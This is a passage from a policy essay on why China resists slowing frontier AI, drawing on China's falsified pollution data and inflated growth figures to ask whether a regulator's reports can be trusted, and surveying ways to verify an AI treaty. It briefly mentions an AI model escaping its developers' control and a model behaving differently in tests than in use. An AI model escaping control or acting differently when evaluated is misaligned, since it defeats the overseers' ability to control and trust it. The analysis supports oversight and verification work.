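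Huang Ping, a scholar in Hong Kong, bases his advice on this preference. In Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, he argues that China is weak at making original breakthroughs ("0 to 1") but strong at spreading them through the economy ("1 to 10"). He recommends keeping roughly level with the United States in the most urgent areas without trying to crush it. A China that followed his advice might never race to be first, but it could not stop while the United States kept advancing, or it would fall behind.

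Doubts about superintelligence may also be fading. At the Hong Kong forum, panellists reportedly agreed that the industry is already dealing with recursive self-improvement. Chinese companies are building larger models, and Alibaba has promised some with five to ten trillion parameters. If Beijing has held back because it doubted that superhuman AI was near, a breakthrough could end its restraint just as it became important.

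### An answer to American chip controls

The last explanation is that Beijing's refusal has little to do with authoritarian rule. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* reports that on 1 December the commerce ministry accused Washington of trying to suppress Chinese AI through its rules on computing power and chips. A democracy would probably also refuse to slow down if the companies suggesting it were lobbying to keep that country behind.

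A 2025 RAND report, cited in HK01's *AI科企巨頭齊呼籲發展減速*, calls the race towards artificial general intelligence a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. China gains an advantage by racing if the United States slows down, and avoids falling behind by racing if it does not. The United States faces the same incentives, so both race, although both might prefer that they both go slowly.

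RAND's dilemma holds only while both governments think the gains from being first outweigh the risks. If China's leaders came to believe that the winner would probably lose control of its own AI, racing would no longer be their best choice, whatever the Americans did. Tegmark and RAND therefore disagree less about the Party's motives than about how likely it thinks a catastrophe is.

Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, told HK01 that the two countries have extremely little trust in each other and that neither seems to have an incentive to limit its industry first. The events of the autumn support her view, since an elected government and an authoritarian one both refused the same proposal.

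The type of government still affected the debate. In the United States, company heads asked for limits, researchers resigned in protest, and Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development. Senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not proposed slowing down for safety. They may disagree with the Americans, or they may think it unwise to contradict the government. Either way, Xi would face less public pressure to stop than an American president would, although he could impose a halt more easily.

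### How China might behave at the frontier

All four explanations fit most of what Beijing did in 2026, because China was not in the lead and nobody with authority offered it a deal. But they predict different behaviour if Chinese models become the best in the world.

| Explanation | What China would do at the frontier | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The Party fears losing control | Stop or slow training when tests show that people cannot control a model, including in military laboratories | It continues after a serious escape by one of its own models |
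| A follower has little to lose | Drop its cautious language, or loosen its rules, as chips become plentiful | It adopts binding limits on capability once it can exceed them |
| Growth comes first | Put most of its computing power into useful products, and continue towards superhuman AI if that looks profitable | It gives up a large economic gain because of a distant danger |
| It is answering American pressure | Keep racing without a deal, but negotiate if Washington eases chip controls or accepts equal limits | It rejects an equal offer that both sides could check |

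The evidence from 2026 fits the last two explanations best. Gao's priorities and the exemption of domestic training from the draft export controls suggest that Beijing wants fast development. The anger at Amodei's plan was largely about its chip controls and its aim of keeping China behind. The evidence for fear of losing control is mostly statements and a voluntary framework, none of which has yet slowed China's progress. But an accident could make that fear much stronger. In Zhang's account of Chinese regulation, officials are lenient until the leaders see a threat and then act very harshly, which suggests that a Chinese slowdown might come suddenly and late.

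An American president could test the fourth explanation without waiting for China to take the lead, by offering to limit both countries' AI on equal terms. Chan thinks such a treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. It would also need a way to check that both sides had slowed down.

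## Whether outsiders can rely on an authoritarian regulator's word

If China agreed to limit its frontier AI, a Chinese regulator would have to enforce the limit, and other governments would have to decide whether to believe its reports. Their decision should depend on three questions:

- Does the regulator want the limit?
- Does it know what companies, laboratories and local officials are really doing?
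- Will it report what it knows, even when the facts embarrass the government?

A regulator can mislead outsiders if it is either dishonest or misinformed. Soviet leaders knew about their germ weapons and lied about them. An honest regulator may also pass on false figures because its subordinates have deceived it, as happened during China's campaign against air pollution.

### China's war on pollution

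By 2013 China's average income was about $7,000, more than ten times the 1985 level, and its northern cities had some of the world's worst smog. That year the government declared a "war on pollution". It cut excess capacity in coal, steel and cement and promoted heavy investment in equipment to reduce emissions.

China's air became much cleaner. The Air Quality Life Index, which estimates pollution from satellite data and ground readings, shows that fine particles fell by about 40 percent across the country between 2013 and 2022. In Beijing, the official yearly average fell from 89.5 micrograms per cubic metre in 2013 to 30.5 in 2024, which was still six times the World Health Organization's guideline.

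As China grew richer, it did restrain its own industry to reduce air pollution, at a real cost to some producers. But the campaign did not require it to give up any military power, and the public could see the smog. People also had pollution data that the government did not control, because the US embassy in Beijing began posting hourly particle readings on Twitter in 2008. These were typically higher than the official figures, and many Chinese people began to doubt the official ones.

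### Automatic monitors and the 35 percent jump

Doubts about China's official pollution data were justified. Until 2012, city environmental bureaus collected pollution readings and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them. The government then connected the monitoring stations to a network that reported readings automatically. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) used this change to measure how much pollution the bureaus had been hiding.

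Greenstone and colleagues identified when 123 cities, with 654 stations, changed their pollution reporting systems, and compared readings just before and just after each change. Actual pollution would not be expected to jump on that day, so a sudden rise would suggest that the earlier figures were too low. Reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres wide, rose by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 percent of the average after the change. The published version of the study, from 2022, gives the same percentage and describes the increase as lasting.

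Several checks support this interpretation. Neither satellite measurements of haze, nor the weather, nor readings from American consulates changed abruptly at the switch, and the equipment for measuring PM10 stayed the same. The jump in reported PM10 was even larger, at 57 micrograms, in cities that switched exactly on the government's deadline, which suggests that it did not result from cities choosing a convenient date to hide their earlier cheating.

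Cheating was common but far from universal. The researchers could estimate the jump separately for 74 cities, and it was positive and statistically significant in 33. *Automating air pollution monitoring* (American Economic Association, 2022) concludes that manipulation was widespread rather than concentrated in a few places. Poorer cities and those with dirtier air cheated more. The link with income gives some support to the idea that regulators become more honest as a society grows richer, but richer cities may differ in other ways, such as having better-trained officials.

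False readings misled the central government and also harmed the public. After the switch to the new system, online searches for anti-haze masks roughly tripled. News coverage of the system may have caused part of the increase, but people had evidently been buying too little protection.

### Why officials falsify, and how they adapted

Chinese city leaders win promotion partly by meeting targets. If their own staff also measure the results, falsifying a number is easier than closing a steel mill. The pattern of cheating fits this motive. PM10 determined a city's score on the old pollution index more than 90 percent of the time, so officials had little to gain by altering readings for other pollutants. At the switch, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 percent, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change.

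Automation made this kind of cheating harder. Stations sent their readings to the central government in real time, so local staff could not leave out the worst hours. Software compared readings from neighbouring stations and flagged inconsistencies. A yearly average also required data from at least 324 days, up from 60.

Local officials then began to tamper with the air reaching the sensors. Some sprayed water nearby, and officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government took the stations away from city bureaus and hired six private firms to run them.

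Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, find that this reform was also weakened when cities began to give other government contracts to the firms that monitored them. The probability of such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 percent. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported cleaner air but satellite data showed no change, and officials punished fewer polluters near the stations. Fisman and colleagues estimate that collusion undid 65 to 130 percent of the reform's benefit in these cities.

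That estimate is uncertain. Yang (2026), in a discussion of *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, points out that the satellite data average pollution over areas about 10 kilometres wide. If officials moved polluters a few kilometres away from a station, the air at the station would really improve while the satellite average stayed the same. A city might also hire the firm that already runs its stations simply because it is convenient. And even if the firms did collude, the reform made cheating more expensive, since officials now had to give the firms contracts in return.

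Some collusion was criminal. In 2018 the authorities detained 16 people in the city of Linfen, including environmental officials and employees of the monitoring firm. The detainees had blocked air inlets, sprayed sensors and restarted equipment at night, which cut the reported pollution by 30 to 50 percent. A former director received two years in prison.

Even with accurate sensors, officials may clean up only the pollution that the sensors can detect. China's water-monitoring stations measure pollution from upstream. According to the University of Chicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient*, local officials therefore had a reason to be strict with factories just upstream of a station and lenient with those downstream.

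In all these cases, the central government wanted accurate figures and its subordinates hid them. Automated sensors helped because the central government was willing to learn the truth and publish it. They would give foreigners little protection if the central government itself wanted to cheat, because it would control the sensor network.

### Inflated growth figures

Economic growth is a better test of what national governments tell the world. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official growth figures for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 with satellite measurements of their brightness at night, which governments can't easily fake.

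Night-time light tends to increase as an economy grows. Martinez found that the same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent, so a true rate of 2 percent would be reported as 2.7 percent. The gap was larger where governments had a stronger incentive to exaggerate or faced weaker constraints.

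Critics can object that light doesn't track output equally well everywhere. *What Can We Learn from Nighttime Lights for Small Geographies?* (2022) examined regions of six countries and found that lights respond less to growth when it comes from farming or occurs in densely populated or higher-output areas. If autocracies depend more on farming, their honestly reported growth could look exaggerated, because a better harvest adds little light. The weaker response at high output would probably make democracies' growth look exaggerated instead, since most rich countries are democracies. Martinez accounted for economic structure and level of development, so this objection may reduce the estimate but probably doesn't explain all of it.

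An average for all autocracies also says little about any one of them. In China's case, economists disagree even about the direction of the error:

| Source | Period | Conclusion about China's official growth |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Years up to about 2015 | Possibly too low, judging by night-time lights |
| Barcelona and colleagues | 2020–2024 | Not overstated |
| Liberty Street Economics | 2021–2024 | Moderately overstated |
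| Rhodium Group | 2025 | Under 3 percent, compared with an official 5.2 percent for the first nine months |

The disagreement partly reflects different methods. *China's GDP Growth May be Understated* (Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin, 2018) uses night-time lights to decide how much weight to give various Chinese indicators. In *Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?* (2025), US Federal Reserve economists Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues combine factory output, retail sales, other countries' exports to China and similar data. They estimate that growth fell by 5 percentage points between early 2014 and early 2015, while the official figures barely moved. Their estimates have closely matched the official figures since 2020. But their method assumes that the long-run trend in the official figures is accurate, so it could miss an exaggeration of the same size every year.

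Liberty Street Economics (2025), a New York Federal Reserve blog, and Rhodium Group's *China's Economy* are more doubtful. Economists still can't agree whether China's economy grew by 3 percent or 5 percent in a year, even though they have far more data about it than outsiders have about China's AI laboratories.

### Democracies falsify too

Some American officials also seem to have avoided measuring bad air. Local agencies run many of the country's pollution monitors, and a county that breaks federal limits can face expensive new rules. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas where agencies seemed to switch off clusters of monitors when they expected high pollution. One monitor in Jersey City took a third fewer samples on days with a pollution alert.

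Other democratic failures were more serious. In 2009 a new Greek government revealed that the budget deficit would be about 12.5 percent of output, not the 3.7 percent its predecessor had forecast. The American aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

A legislature and a free press make such failures harder to hide, as they do with secret weapons work, although Congress investigated Boeing only after people had died. Some independent scrutiny is possible in China. Two of the three researchers who exposed the monitoring contracts work at a university in Shanghai, and they used a government database of contracts. But in 2024 the database's operators restricted public access to the most recent three years, which would make a similar study much harder today.

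The US government also knows less about its own AI companies than the Chinese government might assume. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, note that American companies are not legally required to disclose most information about how they use AI to automate AI research. They want Congress to require more reporting about risks and incidents. Until Congress does, China would have good reason to doubt an American promise to slow down, because US officials could not be sure that companies were complying.

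### Could companies and local officials capture a Chinese AI regulator?

The pollution record suggests how an AI limit might fail inside China even if Xi Jinping sincerely wanted it. A leading AI company brings a city investment, tax revenue and prestige, so local officials might warn it about inspections, accept a weak safety test or leave a new data centre out of a report. The regulator would have little protection from this pressure, given the state's own interests in AI. Under the current exemption for internal use, it might not know about the most dangerous models.

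The reply is that central control can overcome local resistance. *Curbing Elite Capture or Enhancing Resources?* examines a 2016 reform that moved authority over environmental enforcement from counties to cities. It finds that the reform reduced air pollution, probably because local elites lost influence over inspectors rather than because inspectors had more resources. The central government has also sent its own inspection teams to provinces that protected polluters.

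Beijing should find AI easier to control than air pollution, because thousands of factories pollute but only a few Chinese companies can train the largest models. The leadership stopped Ant Group's share listing at the last moment, and it could probably stop a known training run too, whereas an American president who tried the same would face lawsuits.

Central control makes it easier for China's leaders to enforce an order to stop work on a technology, but it also makes it easier for them to exempt the army's laboratories or secretly reverse the order. No Chinese court or newspaper could reveal that they had done so. Foreign governments would therefore need ways to check for themselves.

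### Why a model is harder to inspect than a missile silo

Inspectors can count missile silos from satellite images because a silo is large, stays in one place and has only one purpose, and they can watch a government blow one up. An AI model is a file. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive smaller than a wallet, so inspectors can't confirm that a government has deleted every copy.

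People also have to test a model to find out what it can do, and it may behave differently in a test than in use. The chips that train models can run chatbots or forecast the weather, so a photograph of a data centre doesn't show what its computers are doing.

Inspecting AI is also riskier for the host than inspecting missiles. Counting missiles from space doesn't teach a rival how to build them, but an inspector with full access to a model could steal it. Proposals for checking AI agreements therefore focus on hardware and people, and are designed to answer narrow questions without exposing the model.

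### Five ways to check

| Method | What it would reveal | What it would miss | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Roughly how much computing power a country has | Smuggled chips and much domestic production | In use, but rough for China |
| Data-centre power and location | Large sites and how fast they grow | What the computers do; small or scattered sites | In use for large sites |
| Checks on declared training runs | Whether a run matches its description | Runs that nobody declares | Mostly research |
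| Resident inspectors | Training methods, safety tests and accidents | Laboratories that the host keeps closed | Beginning at one American company |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | Projects whose staff stay silent | Proven with weapons, unreliable for AI |

Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, using features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and people. They conclude that governments could eventually verify rules on AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips. But engineers have yet to build many of the necessary tools or test them against determined cheats.

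**Chip counts** start with the few companies that make advanced chips, most of them outside China, but smuggling makes the totals unreliable. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. Chips made in China are even harder for foreigners to count.

A rough calculation shows why such a wide range matters. Suppose a treaty required governments to declare any training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in China's draft export rules. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 4 × 10^14 operations per second at 40 percent of its top speed, so finishing the run in 100 days would take about 29,000 of these chips. The upper end of the smuggling estimate would be enough for several such runs.

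Outsiders can also check a regulator's claims against data centres' power use, because chips need electricity and cooling. Those 29,000 chips and their supporting equipment would draw about 40 megawatts, as much as some 30,000 American homes. Epoch AI already estimates the power of large data centres from permits and satellite photographs of their cooling equipment. But if the developer spread the training run over a year, it would need only about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts, which would be much easier to hide among ordinary data centres. Newer chips would need less power, and better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability.

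A trusted server could also check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that lets data-centre operators track where their chips are. But China may not accept such features in American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in a chip made for the Chinese market.

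**Checks on declared training runs** would test whether a developer is telling the truth about how it made a model. In a scheme that Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with a record of the data and settings. The chips keep their own log of what they were processing. An inspector picks a random stretch of the training and repeats it on trusted computers. If the result doesn't match the next saved copy, the inspector has reason to doubt the developer's account.

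The scheme needs chips with secure logs, and a place where both governments trust the computers but neither can steal the model. Small numerical differences between computers also make an exact match difficult. Above all, inspectors have to know the chips exist, so the method depends on good chip counts. It would also miss progress that comes from many small experiments rather than one large run.

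**Resident inspectors** could learn much more. Amodei proposed outside evaluators, who could come from groups such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They would also report incidents. He compares them with bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's employees. Inspectors may become lenient if they hope for other contracts from the company they inspect or its city, as China's pollution monitors show. Argentina and Brazil send inspectors to each other's nuclear sites, but the United States and China would each suspect the other's inspectors of spying.

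**Whistleblowers** can expose undeclared work. Chang Hsien-yi revealed Taiwan's renewed plutonium work, and Vladimir Pasechnik revealed the scale of the Soviet germ programme. A secret AI project would need skilled engineers, any of whom might talk. Fist and colleagues want American law to protect whistleblowers. Those in China face a far greater risk, because the revised counter-espionage law of 2023 covers any documents or data related to national security. An engineer who told foreigners about a secret training run could go to prison for many years, so a lack of whistleblowers would not prove that China was complying.

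These methods work better together. A developer can hide a few thousand chips, but to hide a large project it must also explain its electricity use, falsify the logs and keep its staff quiet. Outsiders could probably detect a huge new data centre in China now, but they could not confirm that Chinese laboratories had slowed their research. An agreement that governments could enforce soon would therefore have to limit things outsiders can measure, such as the size of data centres, even though these are only an indirect guide to how dangerous a model is.
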